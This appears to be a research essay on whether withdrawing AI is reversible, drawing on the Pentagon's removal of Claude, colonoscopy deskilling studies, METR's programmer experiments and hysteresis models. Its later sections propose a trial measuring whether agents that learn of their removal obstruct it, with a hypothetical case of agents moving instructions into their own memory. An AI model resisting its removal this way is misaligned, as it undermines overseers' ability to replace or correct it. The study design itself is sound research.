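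The Pentagon found Claude harder to remove. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported that Claude was the only AI model in the Pentagon's classified systems and that officials expected removal to be complex. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. The six-month deadline for removal passed in late August. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still unfinished.

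The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after the order. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's account, reports that staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and for operations against Iran only a week before the announcement. Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

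Kahn is probably right that integration caused much of the delay, but the Pentagon has not explained the delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and few commanders would choose to replace an intelligence tool during a war. A former official also recalled concern about moving to OpenAI and other suppliers, and staff who preferred Claude had a reason to take their time.

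Anthropic challenged the move in court but did not obstruct it. Its chief executive had promised a smooth transition if the Pentagon dropped the company. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the wider federal restrictions in August, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Suppliers of all kinds sue when they lose government business. None of these reports describes Claude itself doing anything to delay its removal.

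None of them gives a price for the migration either. The contract that the Pentagon gave up would reportedly have paid Anthropic up to $200 million, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of leaving. The Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it kept using AI after it replaced Anthropic.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best evidence on whether people keep their skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and used it for only some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations doctors did without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

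*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that 19 doctors found adenomas less often. They found at least one in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

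Critics have proposed other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

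The patients also differed. For example, the share of women fell from 62 to 55 percent. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen, yet it fell. The study still found an effect after adjusting for patients' sex and age, but it could not adjust for workload.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as seeing more of the bowel wall. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, and recommend regular practice with the AI off. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating. They add that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may exaggerate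 its benefits.

The Polish doctors, however, still used the software on some examinations. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was withdrawn. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

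| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which provide the main evidence on each side.

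The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase than in the first, and this ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

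Few other studies help to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. AI can be easy to give up when it has not helped, as it was for Zhou's own hospital unit in California. The unit tried detection software for three months and did not keep it, having found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with the software and 41.8 percent without.

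### Programmers who would rather not go back

Some people can still work without AI but do not want to. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, discovered this when it tried to repeat an experiment. In early 2025 it had paid experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without, and found that AI made them about 19 percent slower. It began a second round in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first.

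More programmers than before refused to join METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

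METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably have done the work without AI, only more slowly, so their reluctance is weak evidence that they lacked the ability. METR's new estimates suggested that AI had begun to save time, by 18 percent for the returning programmers and 4 percent for the new ones, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the true savings are larger, because people held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

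The refusals also imply that other withdrawal experiments with volunteers will tend to make going without AI look easier than it is, because the people who depend on it most are the least likely to volunteer.

A few employers have reversed course after automating people's work. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled plans to cut 45 customer-service jobs after the staff's union argued that calls were increasing. The bank had justified the cuts by pointing to its new AI voice bot. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Both companies changed course while experienced staff were easy to find, and Klarna kept the assistant. Two well-known examples cannot show how often employers reverse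 such decisions, or whether they could still do so ten years later.

### Who resisted and how long it took

The cases differ in what people lost and what they still had.

| Withdrawal | Level | What people could still use | Who resisted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Supplier | GitHub Copilot | Users, by evading the ban | Small losses until the ban ended after four weeks |
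| GPT-4o | System | GPT-5 | Users, by protesting | Six months until final removal |
| Claude Fable 5 | System | Weaker models | No reported resistance | Restored after 19 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Supplier | OpenAI, Google and xAI | Anthropic, in court | Just over seven months |
| Language models in South Korea | Category | Search engines and colleagues | Nobody | Four days, with work postponed |
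| Colonoscopy software in Norway | Category, for one task | The doctors' own eyes | Nobody | No lasting loss found |

All the active resistance in these cases came from people and companies, who used methods familiar from disputes over other products, such as protests, lawsuits and workarounds for bans. This fits the normal-technology view, but it is weak evidence that AI systems won't resist their own removal, because most of these systems had no way to. Software that marks polyps on a screen, for example, cannot interfere with a hospital's purchasing. A better test would be to withdraw an agent that could change files, send messages and control its own permissions, and then check what it had done in the weeks before its withdrawal.

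Passive resistance mattered most at the Pentagon, where engineers had to remove Claude from a larger platform. Comparison with the Department of Health and Human Services suggests that removal takes longer when an organization uses AI more deeply. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and built it into its intelligence work, while the health department had offered it to all staff for less than three months. But the Pentagon was also fighting a war and handling secret data, so depth of use can't explain the whole difference.

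To find out whether recovery slows over time, researchers would have to withdraw the same kind of AI from similar people at different dates. Italy's programmers in 2023 and the Pentagon in 2026 are too different to show a trend. METR's two experiments are the closest to such a comparison, and they suggest that within about a year programmers became less willing to work without AI. METR could not measure whether they had also become less able to work without it.

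Short withdrawals are also a poor guide to long ones. When people expect AI to return, they postpone the tasks they find hardest, as the Korean participants did. If the withdrawal were permanent, they would eventually have to do those tasks, so the losses might grow. But people would also have a reason to relearn old skills, and employers would have a reason to hire, both of which take longer than four weeks.

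Only the Korean and Norwegian studies removed AI as a category, and only for a few days or a single task. Their participants could mostly do the work already. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Nobody has yet studied an organisation that had to give up AI after its experienced staff had left and their replacements had learned the job with AI from the start. One of the Korean students was already in the replacements' position with programming, which she had never done without ChatGPT. She told the researchers that she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

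## Observations that would tell the two views apart

An organisation whose whole staff had learned their jobs with AI would give the clearest evidence of whether people can still go back to working without it. But if they cannot, it is better to find out before many organisations are in that position, so researchers need measurements that can tell the two views apart earlier.

### What researchers have proposed

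*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement that members of both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025, calls for metrics that would distinguish their two futures in advance. It says they were working on some together, but they do not appear to have published any since.

Kapoor and Narayanan have published separate work on measurement, but it concerns what AI can do and how widely people use it. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced a series of tests on real tasks. In the first, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which a person had to fix. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs each stage of a technology's spread with a way to measure it. Benchmarks measure new methods, experiments measure how much products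 help people, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure later adaptation. The slides include no stage in which people go back to doing without the technology, so they offer no way to measure that.

Other proposals have the same gap. When *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what would change their minds, they most often mentioned better coding. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* calls for early indicators of explosive growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists capabilities to monitor, but warns against using them as trip wires, since AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable. Such indicators may help show whether strong AGI is close, but they would not show whether an insurer could stop using the AI it already has.

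*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes closer to proposing observations that would tell the two views apart. It repeats the call in *Gradual Disempowerment* to find the tipping points beyond which people lose influence, and suggests following the same institutions over time, but it doesn't specify what to measure.

The normal-technology view is also hard to test as a whole. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and rest it on a causal framework rather than on any particular effect of AI, so no single number could refute it. Their belief that people can correct mistakes is easier to test.

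### Five signs

The table lists five quantities and what each view predicts for them. An obstacle that nobody wanted would be evidence of a new cause. The other four quantities mainly help show whether familiar causes have passed a threshold.

| What to measure | If AI is a normal technology | If AI differs in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of withdrawing AI from a fixed set of tasks, by length of use | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
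| Extra work needed to remove an agent that can find out about its removal | None, unless a person or company wants it | Some, though nobody wants it |
| Growth in use between the discovery of a fault and its correction | Steady or shrinking from year to year | Larger each year |
| Share of an essential service that staff can deliver without AI | Falls, then settles at a safe level | Keeps falling, despite efforts to rebuild it |
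| How often governments do what most people want, as labour's share of income falls | Unrelated to labour's share | Falls with it |

The **cost of withdrawal** is the output a team loses without AI, plus the cost of retraining. If lost skill is the only problem, this cost should level off, because people have only so much skill to lose. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses illustrative numbers in which someone who relies on AI loses 63 percent of their skill in five weeks and 95 percent in fifteen, so further use would add little to the cost. A cost that kept rising for years would mean that something else was accumulating, such as code that nobody had read. The main confounder is that long-standing users also tend to use AI for more tasks. The cost of giving up electricity rose for decades because people used it for more tasks, so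 the comparison has to cover the same tasks throughout. Employers could collect the data from their own output records.

**Obstacles that nobody wanted.** To measure such obstacles, an investigator would compare two agents that do the same work, only one of which can find out that it is about to be removed, and record the difference in the hours it takes to remove each agent and restore the work. Oberman requires any measure of an adviser's power to be exactly zero when its messages have no effect. Similarly, the difference here should be zero if neither agent can find out about its removal. The main confounder is that the agent may be acting on a human wish. Staff may have asked it to make itself indispensable, or the supplier may have trained it to reduce cancellations, so an independent evaluator would need the agent's logs and the supplier's training instructions. The difference could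 also be negative if an agent that learns of its removal writes helpful notes for whoever takes over.

**Lag in correction.** For each serious fault, researchers would record how much use grew between its discovery and an effective correction. This measure depends on both the speed of adoption and the speed of response. Statistical offices have the figures on use, and regulators could record the dates of discovery and correction. The main confounder is that slow corrections to recent faults will still be unfinished. A list of faults discovered in 2027 and corrected by 2028 includes only the quick corrections, so recent years will always look better than they were. The figures on use also have to come from one consistent survey because, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out, the main surveys count different things. Even a growing lag wouldn't prove failure, since *How Could AI Eliminate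 Humanity?* notes that safeguards may keep an adequate margin while the gap between capability and control widens. It also notes that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

**Fallback capacity.** A regulator could switch off AI in part of a hospital, a payments system or an emergency call centre for a set period, and record how much of the normal workload staff handled to an acceptable standard. The main confounder is that the workload may have grown, so staff who can handle only 60 percent of today's calls may be handling as many as they did before AI. An average test score would also be misleading. In Lambiotte's simulations, populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users ended in opposite states, because skill did more to bring people back to working without AI when it belonged to those who still worked that way. In one case, skill had about three times as much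 influence among them as among AI users. The regulator should therefore count the skilled people who still work without AI.

Employers may not collect these figures unless asked. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that managers' accounts show the savings from AI but not the loss of future expertise. It proposes an index of how much practice junior staff get on work that AI does not cover. A rule reserving some work for people would produce such data continuously and might also prevent the loss. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) predicts that doing 20 percent of tasks without AI would preserve most human capability, though this prediction comes from a model, not a trial.

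**Responsiveness to people.** Political scientists can count how many proposals with majority support become policy within, say, four years, and compare places where labour's share of income has fallen a lot with places where it has not. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did a similar analysis for the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had little independent influence once they accounted for what rich people and organised interests wanted. Responsiveness was weak long before generative AI, so only a further decline would count as evidence. The main confounder is that weaker unions reduce both labour's share and workers' political influence, whether or not AI has replaced anyone.

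### Why hysteresis is not enough

A system shows *hysteresis* if it does not return to its starting state once the cause of a change is gone. A steel needle that has touched a magnet, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet is gone. If a team's output stayed low after it gave up AI, that would also be hysteresis, but it would not prove that AI entrenches itself in a new way.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily ordinary causes produce it. In the paper's model, people can work alone and get a benefit based on their skill, or use AI and get a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people produce similar work. Practice raises skill and relying on AI lowers it. People tend to copy whoever is doing better.

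In one worked example, a fully skilled person working without AI earns 1. As AI slowly improves, hardly anyone uses it until its benefit reaches about 0.925, and then nearly everyone does. If the benefit later falls, people keep using AI until it drops to about 0.325, because they have lost the skill that made working without it worthwhile. At a benefit of 0.6, either hardly anyone or nearly everyone may be using AI, depending on the population's history.

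Even a temporary rise in AI's benefit, such as from a period of low prices, can have this effect. Using a similar model, Lambiotte raised the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 and then lowered it back to 0.6. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect in any simulation, but a 17-week boost left the population dependent on AI in all of them. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so real populations could take far longer to become dependent.

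In the model, relearning a skill faster makes it easier to go back to working alone. In the simplest version, people go back once AI's benefit falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast. How quickly they lost the skill doesn't change this threshold, though it does affect how easily they become dependent. To judge whether people can return, a researcher would therefore need to measure how fast they relearn skills, not only how fast they lose them.

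The AI in these models has no goal and does nothing to keep its users. Arthur's market also shows hysteresis, since technology B stays ahead long after the run of luck that put it there. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), which models financial markets, finds that recovery becomes harder the longer traders have relied on AI, but acknowledges that reorganisation or lost institutional knowledge could have the same effect.

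In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish hysteresis from a slow recovery. Researchers would withdraw AI from groups after different lengths of use and randomly assign some of the groups to retraining. In Battu's model, people rebuild a skill more easily if they still have some of it, along with mentors and working routines. The paper's illustrative numbers imply that a group with more than about 5 percent of full capacity recovers without retraining once AI is withdrawn, while a group with less keeps declining unless retraining lifts it above that level.

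Of the published designs, this one comes closest to distinguishing the two views. It could show that a group was trapped, but not whether the cause was one that earlier technologies lacked. To show that, the experiment has to include a comparison in which ordinary lock-in predicts no difference.

### A withdrawal across 40 teams

Suppose a large insurer has 40 claims teams that use the same agent. They fall into five groups of eight, which have used it for three months, six months, one year, two years and three years. The insurer has records of how many claims each team settled correctly before the team had AI, and sets that level at 100. It counts only the kinds of claim that the teams handled then.

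The trial takes 40 weeks. Every team keeps its agent for the first eight weeks. The insurer then withdraws the agents in four waves, four weeks apart. Each wave contains ten teams, two for each length of time that teams have used an agent. A team works without AI for 12 weeks, gets its agent back, and stays in the trial for at least another eight weeks. At any time some teams have AI, so the insurer can distinguish the effect of the withdrawal from the effect of a storm that increases every team's claims.

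A coin toss decides which of the two matched teams' agents can learn the withdrawal date. Four weeks before the withdrawal, the insurer puts the date in a file that only this agent reads. The other agent gets a similar file without the date. Staff have agreed to take part, but neither they nor the supplier know the date, so neither can prepare.

A team's output before and during the withdrawal shows what it can do with AI and without it. Output afterwards shows how much work the team had postponed. If the team settles far more claims than usual once the agent is back, it had probably put off the hard ones, as people have done in shorter withdrawals.

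The numbers in the next table are invented. They show average output in the twelfth week without AI.

| Earlier use | Ordinary lock-in, agent uninformed | Ordinary lock-in, agent informed | Not ordinary, agent uninformed | Not ordinary, agent informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 6 months | 97 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| 1 year | 94 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| 2 years | 91 | 92 | 80 | 68 |
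| 3 years | 90 | 90 | 62 | 45 |

A result fits ordinary lock-in if a team that has used the AI for three years produces a tenth less than its former output once the AI is removed. Most of that loss comes from the first year of use, and the loss is the same whether or not the agent could find out. The teams still show hysteresis, because their output does not fully recover after the AI is gone.

In the other result, the loss speeds up. The third year of use adds 18 points to the uninformed teams' loss, compared with 12 for the second. This speedup might have an ordinary cause, such as procedures nobody had read. But ordinary lock-in can't explain why teams with informed agents did 8 points worse on average, since the agents that could read the date were chosen at random. Investigators would then search the logs for what those agents did in their last four weeks. They might find, for example,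 that the agents had moved instructions out of shared files and into their own memory.

Teams that had not recovered by the twelfth week could continue without AI, and a random half of them could be retrained, as Battu suggests. If retraining restored their output, the loss would be expensive to reverse but not permanent. If retraining worked for teams that had used AI for one year but not for those that had used it for three, that would be evidence of a threshold.

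The insurer did not choose at random which teams adopted AI early, and early adopters may have been unusually keen or short of staff. This could distort the trial's comparison between lengths of use, though not the one between informed and uninformed agents. An insurer introducing a new agent could avoid the problem by choosing start dates at random, but it would then have to wait three years for the full result.

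Forty teams are also too few to rule out a small effect if the trial finds no difference. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative work in student teams, had planned for 30 teams in each condition, enough to detect a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations four times out of five. By the same calculation, a trial with 20 informed and 20 uninformed agents could detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations with the same reliability. If the standard deviation among similar teams is 8 points, that is a gap of about 7 points, slightly smaller than the invented one. To detect a gap of 3 points, the insurer would need more than 200 teams.

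Companies can run experiments on a larger scale. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that Alibaba randomly chose which of 5,940 new customer-service workers would have an AI assistant for four weeks. However, Alibaba was introducing the assistant, so the workers without it had nothing to give up. Taking away a familiar tool would cost more and annoy more people.

Struggling teams may also stop handing in work, which would make the remaining results look too good. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a workplace trial, 26.8 percent of pairs in one condition produced no document for a task, compared with 4.1 percent in the other. The insurer should therefore keep every team in the analysis and count unsettled claims as unsettled.

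### A forecast with borrowed rates

Without such measurements, forecasts of irreversibility depend on numbers from elsewhere. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments that respond to visible crises and neglect slower problems. As they hand more decisions to AI, their officials lose the ability to question it, which leads to more delegation. In the model, this year's human capacity, C, determines next year's:

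next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI. If they delegate everything and never use their own judgement, capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in under four years. In the paper's main scenario, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

Sahoo did not measure either rate in a government that uses AI. The 8 percent comes from research on outsourcing, prison privatisation and military contracting, among other subjects, and the 9 percent from research on forgetting by people and organisations. One source cited for the monthly loss of complex skills is a 2009 paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is not about officials losing their expertise.

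The form of the equation is a more serious problem. It has no term for training, hiring, practice or anything else that could raise capacity, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. Sahoo tries slower and faster rates and finds that irreversibility arrives after 8 to 50 years, but the outcome stays the same. Sahoo treats this as a sign of robustness, but the equation would give a decline at any positive rates. It also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the most ambitious set of reforms. Lambiotte's result suggests that the missing rate, the speed of relearning, matters most.

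As historical support, Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. The figures may show that governments neglect prevention, but AI was not allocating the budget in those years, so they provide no estimate of how delegating to AI affects officials. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough evidence and that the estimated rates are very uncertain.

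The paper's suggested indicators are more useful than its forecast. They include how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs and how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations. Fewer challenges could mean that officials have given up questioning the AI, or just that it makes fewer mistakes. An auditor could find out which by planting known errors in the recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

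### What two years could show

An insurer could complete the 40-team trial in 2027, so within two years researchers could measure the effect of telling an agent about its removal. The trial would also give a first curve of the losses that follow when an agent is withdrawn. Short-term losses are easy to detect, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found some in a single session of fraction problems. But a trial in 2027 can't show what happens after ten years of use, when the people who remember how the work was done before have left.

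Drills would partly reveal fallback capacity by the end of 2028. One drill shows how much a service can do without AI, and a few more show whether that capacity is rising or falling. The only way to find out whether people can rebuild lost capacity is to try, and a regulator could start with one hospital department while experienced staff are still available to teach. The drills need to begin soon because a test in 2035 can't measure what staff could do unaided in 2027.

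The lag in correction will take longer to measure. Two years would add a handful of quickly corrected faults, but the slow cases that matter most would still be uncorrected. A reliable trend might take most of a decade to establish, and by then a fast-spreading use of AI could be hard to reverse.

Evidence on whether governments still respond to voters is likely to come last. At its recent rate of decline, labour's share of American income would take about 16 years to fall to 40 percent, and researchers would then need several more years to see which popular proposals became law. They might get earlier evidence from regions or industries where AI replaces workers first. If they wait for the national figures and find that governments have stopped responding, voters will have to ask those same governments for a remedy.
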